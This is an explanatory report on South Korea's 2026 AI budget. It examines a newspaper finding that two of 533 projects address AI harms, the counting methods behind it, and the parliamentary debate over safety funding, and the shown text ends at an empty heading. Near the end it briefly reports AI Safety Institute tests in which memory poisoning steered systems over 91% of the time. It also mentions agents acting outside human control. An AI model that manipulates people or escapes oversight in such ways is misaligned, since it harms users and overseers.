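# South Korea's AI spending and the two projects that address AI harms

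## South Korea's AI budget and the bodies that spend it

The South Korean government's AI budget for 2026 is 9.9 trillion won, about $7.4 billion at the exchange rate used by the Korea JoongAng Daily. In September 2026 the newspaper reported in *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* that only two of the government's 533 AI projects for the year directly addressed AI harms. AI harms are damage to people or society from the use or failure of AI, such as fraud, deepfakes or false output.

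A newspaper, not an official auditor, counted the two projects that address AI harms. The 9.9 trillion won figure is official, but the government had never formally added up its AI spending before, as 김 noted in *AI에 나랏돈 10조…‘집행 성적표’가 관건* (2026). No single body spends the money, and officials reached the total by adding up the AI items in the budgets of 41 ministries and agencies. AI makes up about 1.4% of all government spending in 2026, which is about 728 trillion won. That total is calculated from the draft budget for 2027, which is 820.9 trillion won, 93 trillion more than in 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *821조 슈퍼예산 편성...AI·반도체·청년 미래대응 집중*.

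### The goal behind the money

President Lee Jae-myung's government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal officials call "AI G3". Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, said in February 2026 that global AI indexes place the country fourth or fifth, according to ZDNet Korea's *배경훈 부총리 "AI 경쟁력 올릴 골든타임…전부처 총력 대응"* (2026). He called the year a "golden time" for catching up.

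The government's plan for 2026 to 2028, the 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), divides the work into twelve fields: computing infrastructure, next-generation technology, talent, AI models, regulatory reform, the adoption of AI in industry, in public services and in the regions, culture, defence, an "AI basic society" and international initiatives. AI harms do not have their own field, although other fields may include work on them.

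### How the 2026 budget passed

South Korea budgets by the calendar year. Each ministry drafts a spending request, and the finance authorities trim the requests and combine them into one draft budget. The cabinet approves the draft around the end of August and sends it to the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, which votes in December.

Many proposals never reach the Assembly. In the draft for 2027, for example, the finance authorities reduced funding for internet ethics education at the regulator that runs the two projects in the JoongAng article, and left out a scheme of AI vouchers for disadvantaged groups, according to SBS's *방미통위 첫 예산 2,977억 원…AI·미디어 혁신에 집중* (2026). The regulator said it would try to recover the money in talks with the Assembly and the finance authorities. It needs the support of both because, under the constitution, the Assembly can cut an item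 on its own but needs the government's consent to increase or add one. A ministry that never requests a project on AI harms is therefore unlikely to get one.

The cabinet approved the draft 2026 budget on 29 August 2025, with 10.1 trillion won for AI (Asia Business Daily, 2025). The exact request was 10.1398 trillion won. Lee presented the budget to the Assembly on 4 November as the country's first for the AI era. He divided the AI money into 2.6 trillion won for bringing AI into industry, daily life and public services, and 7.5 trillion won for talent and infrastructure.

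The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending plans for legislators, criticised how the AI budget was managed, according to a later report by the Asia Business Daily (2025). It objected that ten ministries were each to run their own part of one programme with the same content. It also found that some projects had skipped the preliminary feasibility study, a review that large projects normally have to pass before they get money, because the budget system files them under telecommunications. Of the 20 new projects that the government exempted from this study for 2026, 14 were AI projects, according to Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?* (2025).

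Opposition parties objected to particular projects, and the Assembly cut 206.4 billion won, or 2%, from the request before passing an AI budget of 9.9334 trillion won on 2 December 2025. The two outlets describe objections about waste, overlap and thin planning, but neither mentions anyone complaining that the budget held too little for AI harms.

The budget is three times the original 2025 budget, which had 3.2576 trillion won for AI, and almost every account, including the JoongAng article, uses this comparison. But the government added money during 2025 through a supplementary budget, and the 10.14 trillion won request exceeded the enlarged figure by 4.48 trillion. That implies about 5.66 trillion won for 2025 as a whole, and growth of roughly 75% to the budget that the Assembly passed. The rise is still very steep, but part of it came a year earlier than the usual comparison suggests.

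### Where the money goes

On 4 March 2026 the government published a single guide to the AI projects of all ministries, with a budget breakdown that ZDNet Korea (2026) reported the same day. The Ministry of Science and ICT has 5.1 trillion won, or 51% of the total. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy has 1.7 trillion (17%), and the Ministry of SMEs and Startups, which supports small and new companies, has 0.9 trillion (9%). The other ministries share about 2.2 trillion. The government published the guide because companies and research institutes had found it hard to pick out the AI projects in the state budget, and it wanted them to be able to plan their own investment around public money.

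The figures below show where the budget grew, by purpose. The 2025 figures come from Bizhankook and exclude the supplementary budget. The 2026 figures are the Budget Office's, as 김 gives them, except the one for talent, which also comes from Bizhankook.

| Purpose | 2025 (trillion won) | 2026 (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology development | 1.66 | 2.9 |
| Infrastructure and research facilities | 0.26 | 2.5 |
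| Adoption of AI in industry, daily life and government | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| Talent | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| All AI spending | 3.26 | 9.93 |

The four purposes add up to about 9.2 trillion won for 2026, so about 0.7 trillion won of the budget either falls outside them or is due to rounding. That gap is hundreds of times larger than the budgets of the two projects in the JoongAng article, so the breakdown is too coarse to show how much the government spends on addressing AI harms.

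Infrastructure spending grew almost tenfold, mostly because the Science Ministry has 2.1 trillion won to expand the supply of computing power. This item is a fifth of the AI budget and is chiefly for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI models. The government plans to have more than 52,000 GPUs by 2028, and the Budget Office regards buying and distributing them as the first real test of the spending.

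Another 0.6 trillion won goes to "AX Sprint", a programme that ten ministries share. (AX, for "AI transformation", is Korean shorthand for using AI across the economy.) The programme pays companies to bring AI products to market quickly and helps with trials, mass production, certification and finding buyers. The government intended to choose 246 products for it, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government Invests 754 Billion Won in AI Commercialization... 'AX-Sprint' Fully Launched*. ZDNet Korea also highlights two investment funds. A fund for "deep tech" and AI startups under the SME ministry gets 300 billion won, and the National Growth Fund, which the Financial Services Commission oversees, gets 200 billion won. These four items make up nearly a third of the AI budget.

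### Three bodies to know

The Ministry of Science and ICT, or Science Ministry, is responsible for research, digital industry and telecommunications, and pays for most of the country's public AI development. It also administers the AI Framework Act, the country's general AI law, which is meant to make AI trustworthy and took effect on 22 January 2026. The ministry's total budget for 2026 is 23.8 trillion won after a supplementary budget, as 서 reported in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (2026), so a little over a fifth of it goes to AI.

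The Korea Media and Communications Commission, or Media Commission, regulates broadcasting and protects users of media and online services. Its work includes countering disinformation and supporting access for disabled viewers. SBS reports that the commission's draft budget for 2027 is 297.7 billion won, 34.6 billion more than in 2026. That puts its 2026 budget at about 263 billion won, roughly one ninetieth of the Science Ministry's. Both projects counted in the JoongAng article belong to the Media Commission. One is a platform where people can report AI harms, and the other gathers evidence on the social risks and opportunities of new technologies.

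The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee, or Strategy Committee, advises the president and reviews and coordinates AI policy across ministries, but it cannot spend money to carry out policy. It began work in September 2025 and became a statutory body in January 2026 under the AI Framework Act. Its name in the English text of the Act is the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). It has ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force, and in February 2026 it adopted the plan with the twelve fields, which contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, according to 머니투데이's *국가AI전략위 성과 발표…배경훈 "AI 정책 지속 점검·지원"* (2026). It also produced the guide to AI projects. Bae, the science minister, runs the ministry with half the money and, as a vice chair of the committee, also helps lead its review of how ministries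 use their funds.

### What a project is

Korean ministries divide their budgets into broad programmes and each programme into projects. Each project has a name, a purpose, a responsible office and an amount for the year. Legislators challenge budgets, and ministries defend them, one project at a time.

Legislators can scrutinize even small parts of the AI budget, as they did in November 2026 with a unit the Science Ministry had set up to hire AI specialists as civil servants and have them build public services. The unit advertised 26 posts and expected to fill seven, 서 (2026) reported in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. The opposition, which also thought the unit duplicated other projects, demanded that the Assembly cut its entire 2027 running budget of 6.8 billion won, and a budget subcommittee postponed its decision. That sum is less than a thousandth of the AI budget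 but nearly five times what the Media Commission's two projects receive together.

AI projects vary widely in size. The government's 9.9 trillion won averages about 18.6 billion won across 533 projects. The Science Ministry alone has 192 AI projects, according to Digital Today (2026), including next-generation generative AI (4 billion won), data for Korean language models (30 billion won) and computing (2.1 trillion won). Another 31 of the 192, all for software and models, share about 638 billion won, less than a third of what the computing project gets. The Media Commission's two projects get 278 million won and 1.14 billion won.

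A single year's sum can also misrepresent a project's size. The industry ministry's project to develop AI chips for use inside devices has 185 billion won in 2026 but will cost 997 billion over its life, according to Bizhankook. For the computing project, a single year's sum overstates its size, because much of the money buys equipment that will last beyond the year.

It is also unclear where one project ends and the next begins. A 20 billion won programme for AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) is split into two projects of 10 billion won each because two agencies each run half. A list could reasonably include AX Sprint once, as a single programme, or ten times, once for each ministry. Such choices may partly explain why counts of the 2026 projects differ so much. The Budget Office counted 738 in January, the Strategy Committee's published list had 741, and the Korea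 JoongAng Daily gives 533, all for the same 9.9 trillion won.

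## How the figure of two in 533 was reached

In the Korea JoongAng Daily article by reporter Choi Hye-ri, a project counted as a dedicated project for addressing AI harms only if it directly mentioned the adverse effects of AI and had money for dealing with them. Only the Media Commission's two projects met both conditions.

Choi opens the article by saying that only two projects address potential harms at all. The two conditions support a narrower claim, because a project can reduce harm without having the word "harm" in its description. Choi also writes that most of the other projects centred on the benefits and commercial potential of AI, in areas such as industrial promotion, technology development and the building of AI systems, but doesn't say how many did not.

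Choi also does not explain who read the project descriptions, which list they came from, or which words the reader looked for. The choice of words could affect the count considerably. Choi wrote the article in Korean, and another reporter translated it with the help of generative AI tools, so "adverse effects" may stand for 역기능 (literally "dysfunction"), which the Science Ministry uses for problems of this kind, or for 부작용 ("side effects"). A search for one word would miss descriptions that contain only the other, and neither search would find a project described only in terms of deepfakes or fraud.

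### The Media Commission's two projects

The smaller project, at 278 million won (about $208,000), is a platform where people can report false output, unethical behaviour, rights violations and criminal misuse. It is almost certainly the commission's 생성형 AI 이용자 참여플랫폼, or Generative AI User Participation Platform, which dates from 2025 and has the same purpose. Users report a risk they find in an AI service, and the commission reviews the report and asks the company to fix the problem. The commission is also supposed to use the collected cases when it makes policy to protect users.

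Han Jun-ho, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Party, obtained the platform's results from the commission, and 박 (2026) reported them in *생성형AI 위험 제보 387건...사업자 4곳 중 3곳은 '무응답'*. From January to September 2026 the platform received 387 reports, or about ten a week. The commission passed 218 of them to companies, which answered 53 and left 165 unanswered. The cases that foreign AI companies did not answer included sexual deepfakes, leaks of personal data and misuse of medicines.

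In the six cases it took most seriously, the commission consulted experts twice and then asked companies to establish the facts and submit plans for improvement. The records Han obtained contain only one reply. The unanswered cases include a violation of a person's rights to their own image and a case of racial bias, both of which the experts had judged serious. The commission says it telephones companies that do not reply. Some companies say they have acted, but it is not clear what they changed, and the commission gave no clear examples of policies that the reports had influenced. Han wants the commission to publicise the platform and wants companies to cooperate more.

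If reports keep arriving at the same rate, the platform will receive a little over 500 in 2026, at a cost of about 540,000 won ($400) each. The newspaper's count is based on whether a project has a purpose and a budget, so the platform would count as one project regardless of how many reports it received or how many of them companies answered.

The larger project, at 1.14 billion won (about $850,000), pays for research into the social risks and opportunities of emerging technologies, possible threats to users' rights, and whether the government needs to intervene. Choi does not give the project's official name, and it is unclear what it has produced.

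Several pieces of the commission's recent work would fit the description. In January 2026 it published a guide to how existing telecommunications law applies to AI services, prepared with outside lawyers and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state-funded policy institute, according to ZDNet Korea. In May the commission and the institute began the second term of a public-private council on protecting users of AI services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Examining the Side Effects of AI Services*. The commission has also had a group of experts studying a possible AI user-protection law since 2024, as iNews24 reported in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026). The 1.14 billion won may have paid for some or none of this work.

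Counting the research project was generous. It covers the opportunities and risks of emerging technologies in general, so only part of it concerns AI harms. It also has four fifths of the two projects' combined funding. A stricter reader of the same descriptions could have counted only one dedicated project, with 278 million won.

### The shares by number and by money

Together the two projects cost 1.418 billion won (about $1.06 million). That is 0.014% of the 9.9 trillion won AI budget, which Choi rounds to 0.01%. The two projects make up 0.38% of the 533 projects.

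The two projects' share of the project count is 26 times their share of the spending because both are very small. They average 709 million won, compared with 18.6 billion for all 533 projects. They are also small for the Media Commission, together making up roughly 0.5% of its budget for the year.

### Why 533 and not 741

The Strategy Committee's March guide covers 741 projects, according to Digital Today. Kim Don-jeong, a professor at Korea University, repeated that number in July in a presentation on government support for AI, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026). The Korea JoongAng Daily gives 533 projects, 208 fewer, for the same 9.9 trillion won. The public accounts don't establish where 533 comes from, though some explanations fit better than others.

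One possible explanation is that somebody merged entries. This would keep the total at 9.9 trillion won, which supports the explanation, but combining all the parts of AX Sprint, the most obvious candidate, would remove ten entries at most. The other 198 or so would have to come from many smaller combinations.

Another possible explanation is that somebody filtered the list, for instance to remove projects with only a slight connection to AI. The 533 projects should then add up to less than 9.9 trillion won, unless the removed ones had tiny budgets or the newspaper kept the old total. Leaving out a large ministry does not produce 533 either. The list would have 549 projects without the Science Ministry's 192, and about 690 without the industry ministry's fifty or so. Both cuts would also take trillions of won off the total.

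The count may also be based on a different list, such as the ministries' own budget documents, where officials could have grouped the same spending into fewer projects.

The choice of list doesn't affect the share of money, since both project counts go with the same budget, and it changes the share of projects only slightly. Two projects in 741 is 0.27%, so dedicated projects look even rarer on the longer list than in the article. But that percentage assumes that none of the 208 additional entries is a dedicated project. If the newspaper's list was filtered, nobody may have checked those entries, and 0.27% would be a minimum.

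### A project the count may have missed

At least one other project seems to meet the newspaper's criterion. On 9 February 2026 the Science Ministry and its Korea Internet & Security Agency invited bids for a project to test and spread technology against the adverse effects of AI. The title of the ministry's notice, *2026년 AI 역기능 대응 기술 실증‧확산사업(R&D연계형)공고* (2026), includes the words "AI 역기능" (AI adverse effects). The budget is 2.7 billion won (about $2 million), nearly twice the combined budget of the Media Commission's two projects.

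The ministry defines adverse effects as problems that arise when people deliberately misuse AI, or when its use has negative results that its developers did not intend. Its examples are deepfakes, voice phishing (telephone fraud), copyright infringement and algorithmic bias. For 2026 the whole sum goes to a single trial of deepfake detection that runs on the user's own device. Bidders must build on technology from earlier government-funded research and have a partner that can test it in real conditions, such as a bank, a telecommunications company or an online platform. Small companies must pay at least a quarter of the cost themselves, and large ones at least half. The work must finish by 18 December 2026.

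This project's stated purpose is to address AI harms, and it has money to do so. It is unclear why it is not among the two. It may be part of a larger budget project, and a list of projects would then show only the larger one, under another name. The money may also come from the Information and Communications Promotion Fund, whose rules the notice cites. That is a public fund with its own accounts, so a list of ordinary budget items would leave the project out. Or the person who counted may have overlooked it.

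The omission is more puzzling because Choi's article cites a Science Ministry official who told the newspaper that the draft 2027 budget included a project to demonstrate and expand measures against the adverse effects of AI. That description is very close to the title of the February notice, so the official was probably describing the next year of a project that was already running.

The table shows how much the result depends on which projects count. The second row leaves out the Media Commission's research because it is only partly about AI harms. The third row counts the deepfake trial as well as both of the commission's projects and, for simplicity, leaves the total number of projects unchanged.

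| Projects counted as dedicated | Share of 533 projects | Share of 741 projects | Budget (billion won) | Share of the 9.9 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two in the article | 0.38% | 0.27% | 1.418 | 0.014% (one won in 7,000) |
| The reporting platform alone | 0.19% | 0.13% | 0.278 | 0.003% (one won in 36,000) |
| The two plus the deepfake trial | 0.56% | 0.40% | 4.118 | 0.042% (one won in 2,400) |

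Including or excluding one borderline project changes the result more than choosing between the two lists, which differ by 208 entries. Adding the deepfake trial nearly triples the money counted as addressing AI harms, and removing the research project cuts it by 80%. Because so few projects count, a single mistake or judgement call can change the result several-fold. In every row, though, the share stays below 1% of projects and 0.1% of spending.

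### The limits of counting projects

A count of projects gives the same weight to the Science Ministry's 2.1 trillion won computing project and the Media Commission's reporting platform, although the first has about 7,500 times the budget of the second. The government could also change the count without spending more. The number of dedicated projects would fall from two to one if the Media Commission put its two projects under one name, and could rise by five if the Science Ministry split its deepfake trial among five agencies.

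The count also depends on what officials chose to write. If the descriptions came from the March guide, officials compiled them for companies and research institutes seeking public money, so they had more reason to describe what a project would fund and might lead to than what could go wrong. This may partly explain why the descriptions of the other 531 projects don't mention harm. It doesn't explain the lack of projects dedicated to AI harms as well, because officials would have reason to mention harms when seeking bidders for those projects. For example, the Science Ministry put the adverse effects of AI in the title of its notice when it wanted companies to work on them.

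A project with a different purpose can also include work on harms. In June 2026 the Science Ministry presented ten AI services for everyday life, which the law firm Shin & Kim described in *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026). Most are conveniences, such as advice on taxes or on where to buy cheap groceries. But one includes a tool that automatically finds sexual exploitation material involving children, and another is meant to counter voice phishing. The programme's general aim is to let people feel the benefits of AI in their daily lives, and anyone who read only that would group it with the projects that promote AI.

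Even people who read the details could disagree about whether such services should count. These services use AI against crimes that existed long before it. Criminals now use AI for some of these crimes, so a tool against phone fraud may well stop some AI harms, but the government did not necessarily fund it for that reason. The newspaper avoids this problem by counting only projects whose descriptions directly mention AI's adverse effects, which leaves out any that reduce AI harms but are described in other terms.

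Safety and reliability projects, which are meant to make AI systems secure, tested or trustworthy, are the largest group the test excludes. The Science Ministry official told the newspaper that including them would raise the number of relevant projects for 2027. The ministry plans to spend a little under 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. That is roughly twenty times the 2026 budget of the Media Commission's two projects.

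So the count is a poor measure of how much the government spends on reducing AI harms, but it is better evidence of how rarely a ministry makes AI harms the stated purpose of a project. That would be rare even if the newspaper had missed nine out of every ten dedicated projects, since there would then be 20 among the 533, or fewer than 4%.

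## The case that the government neglects AI harms

Few of the government's critics object to AI spending itself. Hahn So-won, a professor of psychology at Seoul National University, told the Korea JoongAng Daily that developing the AI industry is "of course important". But she complained that policy now seems to serve only that purpose, while AI use weakens people's ability to learn and damages their relationships. She wants the government to restore some balance, at least in its policies.

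Jeong Jong-oh made a similar complaint in an iNews24 column in October 2026, arguing that the Science Ministry puts promotion ahead of safety and AI ahead of other science. Because its minister is also a deputy prime minister, Jeong thinks the ministry should find the problems that other ministries overlook and get those ministries to act. The problems listed in the column include privacy, safety testing, rights over data, workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the gap between people who can use AI and people who cannot.

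Neither critic shows that promotion has taken money away from work on harms. That work costs so little that the government could pay for it without buying noticeably fewer GPUs. Promotion is more likely to draw attention away from harms, because a ministry with orders to make the country a top-three AI power has little reason to propose projects that don't serve that goal.

The draft budget for 2027 cuts the Media Commission's internet ethics education and, according to ZDNet Korea, cuts a survey of AI's effects on society by 14%. The same draft increases the Science Ministry's AI budget by about 85%. Both cuts fit the view that the government neglects AI harms. They save very little, so a shortage of money does not explain them well. The survey cut may have another explanation, though, because a survey can cost less to repeat than to design.

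### Why critics think the state has to act

A source in the IT industry told the Korea JoongAng Daily that AI is like a festival that companies profit from and users enjoy. The source said the government has to think about the noise, rubbish and disorder.

Economists call such a cost a negative externality because it falls on people who neither made the product nor bought it. Suppose a company sells a tool that imitates voices, and a criminal uses it to trick a pensioner out of her savings. The company keeps the subscription fee, and the pensioner bears the loss. A safeguard would cost the company money and might send honest customers to a rival without one. The company will therefore do less to prevent fraud than would be worthwhile for society, even if nobody there wants to harm her.

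Kim Myung-joo, who heads the state's AI Safety Institute, expects such harms to grow as AI agents take over more tasks. He told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that an agent that deletes the wrong files or makes a mistaken payment can harm people who have never used AI. His example of deliberate misuse was cheating in the national university entrance exam, held on the day of the interview. If some candidates secretly get answers through AI glasses, he said, honest candidates are put at a disadvantage.

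Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back alone. At a forum in December 2025, which ZDNet Korea covered, Kim recalled that Google had once said it could not release an AI platform until it could control the social and ethical risks. Google then released its chatbot Bard, which produced false output, and said it could not retreat from AI. The argument also has some support in Korea, where AI companies left most of the Media Commission's reports unanswered.

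Markets also tend to produce too little knowledge about harms. A good study of how chatbots affect teenagers would help parents, schools and AI companies, whether or not they had paid for it. A company that paid for the study would help its rivals for free and might produce evidence against its own product.

This reasoning supports state action more strongly than state spending, because a government can also make companies pay for the damage or require safeguards by law. Choi Min-hee, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Party, argued for state action in April 2026, when others wanted to suspend the regulatory parts of the AI Framework Act. According to ZDNet Korea, she said that if efficiency were all that mattered, Samsung might as well run the country. She was defending minimum rules, such as labels on AI-generated material, rather than a budget.

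The festival comparison also fits overdependence less well than some other harms, because overdependence mostly hurts the user, who chose the product. To justify state action, critics have to argue that users, especially children, cannot foresee damage that builds up over years. They also need research showing that the damage is real.

### Research that struggles for money

The Korea JoongAng Daily cited an unnamed professor of social sciences who said that humanities research and long-term studies on AI's risks both struggle to get funding. The professor blamed a perception that such work doesn't make money quickly or gets in the way of industry. Hahn said that research on AI's risks is beginning in Korea but much of it concerns ethics. She said studies of social and emotional effects remain very scarce because they take so long.

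Studies of AI's harms take long because the best way to do them is to follow the same people for years, in a longitudinal study. To find out whether chatbots weaken children's reading, for example, researchers would test a group of children before they start using chatbots, record how much each child uses them, and test the whole group again every year. Without the first round of tests, called the baseline, researchers who find that heavy users read badly can't tell whether chatbots weakened the children's reading or weak readers turned to chatbots for help.

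Later funding therefore cannot fully make up for a late start. A researcher who wins a grant in 2030 cannot go back and test children as they were in 2026. By then, children who do not use AI may be few and unusual in other ways, which would make them a poor comparison group. Old school results could supply some of the missing data on reading or arithmetic, but they are unlikely to contain much about friendships. Researchers can still collect some baselines by starting with children too young to use chatbots, or by measuring people before they hand their everyday tasks to AI agents.

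South Korea's government could fund studies of this kind despite its yearly budgets, since it already supports other AI work, such as the industry ministry's chip project, for years at a time.

The evidence for the funding complaint is thin, however. It comes from two academics who spoke to one newspaper, and neither said how many proposals the funding agencies reject. Some research on AI harms does get state money. ZDNet Korea reported in January 2026 that the Science Ministry had funded work by Simon Woo, a computer scientist at Sungkyunkwan University, on detecting deepfakes and on "machine unlearning", which removes particular data from a model already trained on it. The deepfake research came under a programme for technology against digital "adverse effects".

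Woo agrees with the critics that investment in safety and countering harms must accompany development, but he also presents that investment as a matter of national competitiveness. His research can lead to tools that companies and agencies use, while a ten-year study of loneliness probably can't. The complaint of government neglect is therefore more believable for research on people than for research on AI harms in general.

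### Workers missing from a survey

The government does pay for some social research. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), which is under the Science Ministry, is surveying AI's effects on jobs and daily life and plans to publish the results in December 2026. The final design includes questions for executives and personnel managers at 500 companies but leaves out a survey of workers that was in the original plan.

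ZDNet Korea reported that Kim Seon-min, a legislator from the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, criticised this on 15 October. Kim said the agency was studying the effect on jobs without asking the people who do them. Workers also had little influence on the questions, since only one of the seven experts who reviewed the questions specialised in employment.

Managers can report which tasks they have automated and how many people they intend to hire. They know less about whether AI has made the work more intense or left staff afraid for their jobs, and they have less reason to report it. Even a survey of employees would miss people who have already lost their jobs and young people who were never hired. If NIA repeats the survey in later years, it can compare managers' answers with those from 2026, but it will have no baseline for workers.

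Kim also objected that nobody was responsible for combining data from different ministries and turning the findings into policy. Kim argued that the law gives the government a duty here, but that the government has cut the survey's budget to 430 million won for 2027 and built no system to carry it out. Kim found a similar weakness in NIA's work on high-impact AI, the AI Framework Act's term for AI that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. All eight people who do this work at NIA also have other duties, and the agency's plan assigns only 30% of their work to high-impact AI. If that holds for each of them, it comes to about two and a half full-time posts.

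Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the Science Ministry, answered that the ministry would hold a meeting in December to involve labour more and would set up a governance system. NIA's president, Kim Hyung-chul, admitted that staffing had fallen short and said he would consider adding people. The survey results are also due in December, so the ministry's plans are more likely to help the next survey than this one.

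Christopher Khatouki, an Australian researcher, sees such omissions as part of a longer pattern. In *What 'green transition' can teach Seoul about its AI ambitions*, published in The Korea Times, he compares AI policy with the "green growth" strategy that President Lee Myung-bak announced in 2008. That strategy also promised new industries and jobs, and the 50-member commission that discussed it had no representative from the labour movement. Labour groups came to regard the strategy as greenwashing. In 2022 a later government removed union representatives from its climate commission, and the next year the Federation of Korean Trade Unions and power workers sued over a carbon-neutrality plan made without them.

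Khatouki was writing about industrial strategy, not the NIA survey. He fears a repeat of the green-growth history because President Lee Jae-myung announced three AI and chip "megaprojects" in June 2026 after consulting almost nobody outside the major business groups. He also credits the government with proposing an employment-stability plan soon afterwards. The green-growth history is good evidence that leaving unions out leads to conflict, but weaker evidence that including them would have produced better policy. Metalworkers and their employers did, however, reach an agreement on job security and retraining in 2021.

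### Criticism from the ruling party

Kim Seon-min spoke at the parliamentary audit, the annual autumn hearings where National Assembly committees question ministries about their work. Members of the president's own Democratic Party also criticised AI policy at the audit, and one of them, Lee Ju-hee, made the most direct argument about money.

Lee obtained figures from the Science Ministry and presented them on 6 October. 박 reported that the ministry spent 36 won on performance and infrastructure for every won it spent on AI safety and trust in 2024, and that the ratio was 224 to one in the 2027 draft budget. The argument for more money was that hacking with AI continues and that AI agents acting outside human control keep appearing.

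Lee's argument is harder to dismiss than the newspaper's count of two projects. Her category covers safety testing, deepfakes and ethics assessments, so the ministry cannot say she overlooked safety work under other names. But the ratio rises whenever the government buys more GPUs, even in a year when it also spends more on safety, as it plans to in 2027. The figures are good evidence of the ministry's priorities but weak evidence of how much money safety work needs.

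Lee asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator on AI, and the ministry is due to announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Bae, the science minister, had written that Korea should press the accelerator on AI research and industry but also needed brakes that worked, iNews24 reported. Jeong quotes this in the column and accuses the ministry of talking about brakes without fitting them. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with 9.4 trillion won for the ministry's AI work, The Korea Times reported in *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). That is about the same total as in the draft Lee had criticised.

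On 23 October Lee described a study in which AI models received data on 10,000 virtual Koreans and answered questions from national statistics. The results contained no registered disabled people, migrants or members of sexual minorities, as 이 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프런티어 모델 개발 필요성도 있다"…AI 해킹 대응·부처 협력 강화*. Lee warned that public welfare services that rely on AI could overlook the same groups. Bae replied that nobody can remove such bias completely, but he promised closer checks on the data behind the government's welfare and care services.

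The parties agreed more on security. Lee called the government's response to AI hacking scattered and slow, and members of the opposition People Power Party also criticized its handling of security, according to 세계일보's *여야, 과방위 종합감사서 'PHP 취약' 정부 대응 질타…"느리고 안일"*. In September, another Democratic Party legislator, Lee Hoon-gi, had complained that the Science Ministry's anti-hacking budget was equal to only 1.6% of its AI budget, as 강 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*.

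But the ruling party has no common position on AI harms. On the day Lee Ju-hee asked about safety funding, her colleague Lee Jeong-heon brought two Chinese humanoid robots into the hearing to show how far Korea had fallen behind. Bae agreed that past investment had been far too small, according to 세계일보's *국감장서 춤춘 中 로봇… 피지컬 AI 격차 지적 [2026 국정감사]* (2026).

The People Power Party had attacked the 2026 budget on different grounds, objecting to projects that use AI to look after lonely people, for example with sensors that trigger a welfare check if nobody opens the refrigerator for three days. The party called such projects "far removed from genuine caregiving", according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *PPP slams Lee administration's 'superficial' AI budget proposals and high AI spending* (2025). This objection resembles Hahn's worry about relationships, except that here the state would be replacing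 human contact with AI.

### More money, more research or slower development

Bae's post about the accelerator was a reply to calls from abroad for slower AI development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed pacing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety measures could catch up. iNews24 reported that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with the general direction. Bae answered that Korea could not risk slowing down. Hahn, Jeong and Lee Ju-hee had not asked for a slowdown, and Khatouki writes explicitly that Korea can move quickly and listen to workers as well, so Bae's answer does not address their complaints.

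The concerns of Kim Woo-young, another Democratic Party legislator, are closer to Amodei's. He told the audit that controlling AI matters more than aligning its aims with people's. He cited AI Safety Institute experiments in which defences mostly failed against three kinds of attack. When attackers planted biased information in a system's memory, the outcome matched their intentions more than 91% of the time, 이 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*. Kim wants countries to restrain one another, as they do with nuclear weapons. Bae called Amodei's warning contradictory but agreed that people need a "kill switch" for AI.

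Kim Hyun, also of the Democratic Party, opposes slower AI development in Korea because she thinks the country still has to build up its own capability. To counter deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud, she mainly proposes teaching people to recognise them (OhmyNews, *"AI로 인류 멸종? 한국은 다른 것부터 고민해야 한다"*, 2026).

Critics who want more money and critics who want more research may also want different things. The Science Ministry could double its spending on safety and trust, as Lee Ju-hee's argument suggests it should, and put the whole increase into testing models and detecting deepfakes. That would not fund the long-term study of learning or relationships that Hahn wants, or the survey of workers that Kim Seon-min wants.

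## The government's case for building AI capability first

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, defended the government's priorities most fully in a social media post on 16 September 2026. He argued that slowing down means something different for a country that already leads in AI than for one still catching up and having to create new markets. According to iNews24, he expects the gap between countries with frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and those without it to affect industry, the economy and national security. He also wrote that Korea has to move beyond language models to models that interpret images and models that turn visual input into a robot's actions.

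Bae's slogan is "speed responsibility" instead of "speed control", meaning that safety technology and rules should speed up along with AI development so that the country does not have to choose between them. According to Seoul Shinmun (2026), the government similarly thinks the industry can move faster if officials clearly define the risky uses of AI and attach duties to them.

Bae repeated the slogan at a meeting of ministers on 30 September and named deepfakes, cyber threats and breaches of privacy as risks that need firmer safeguards. OhmyNews names four of the meeting's five agenda items, and all four concern research, patents or new industries. Safeguards had received more attention at an earlier meeting of the same group, on 29 May, which discussed a plan to protect private companies from cyberattacks that use AI, according to 머니투데이 (Money Today). At that meeting, Bae compared the AI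 race to an all-out national war effort.

### Urgency and growth

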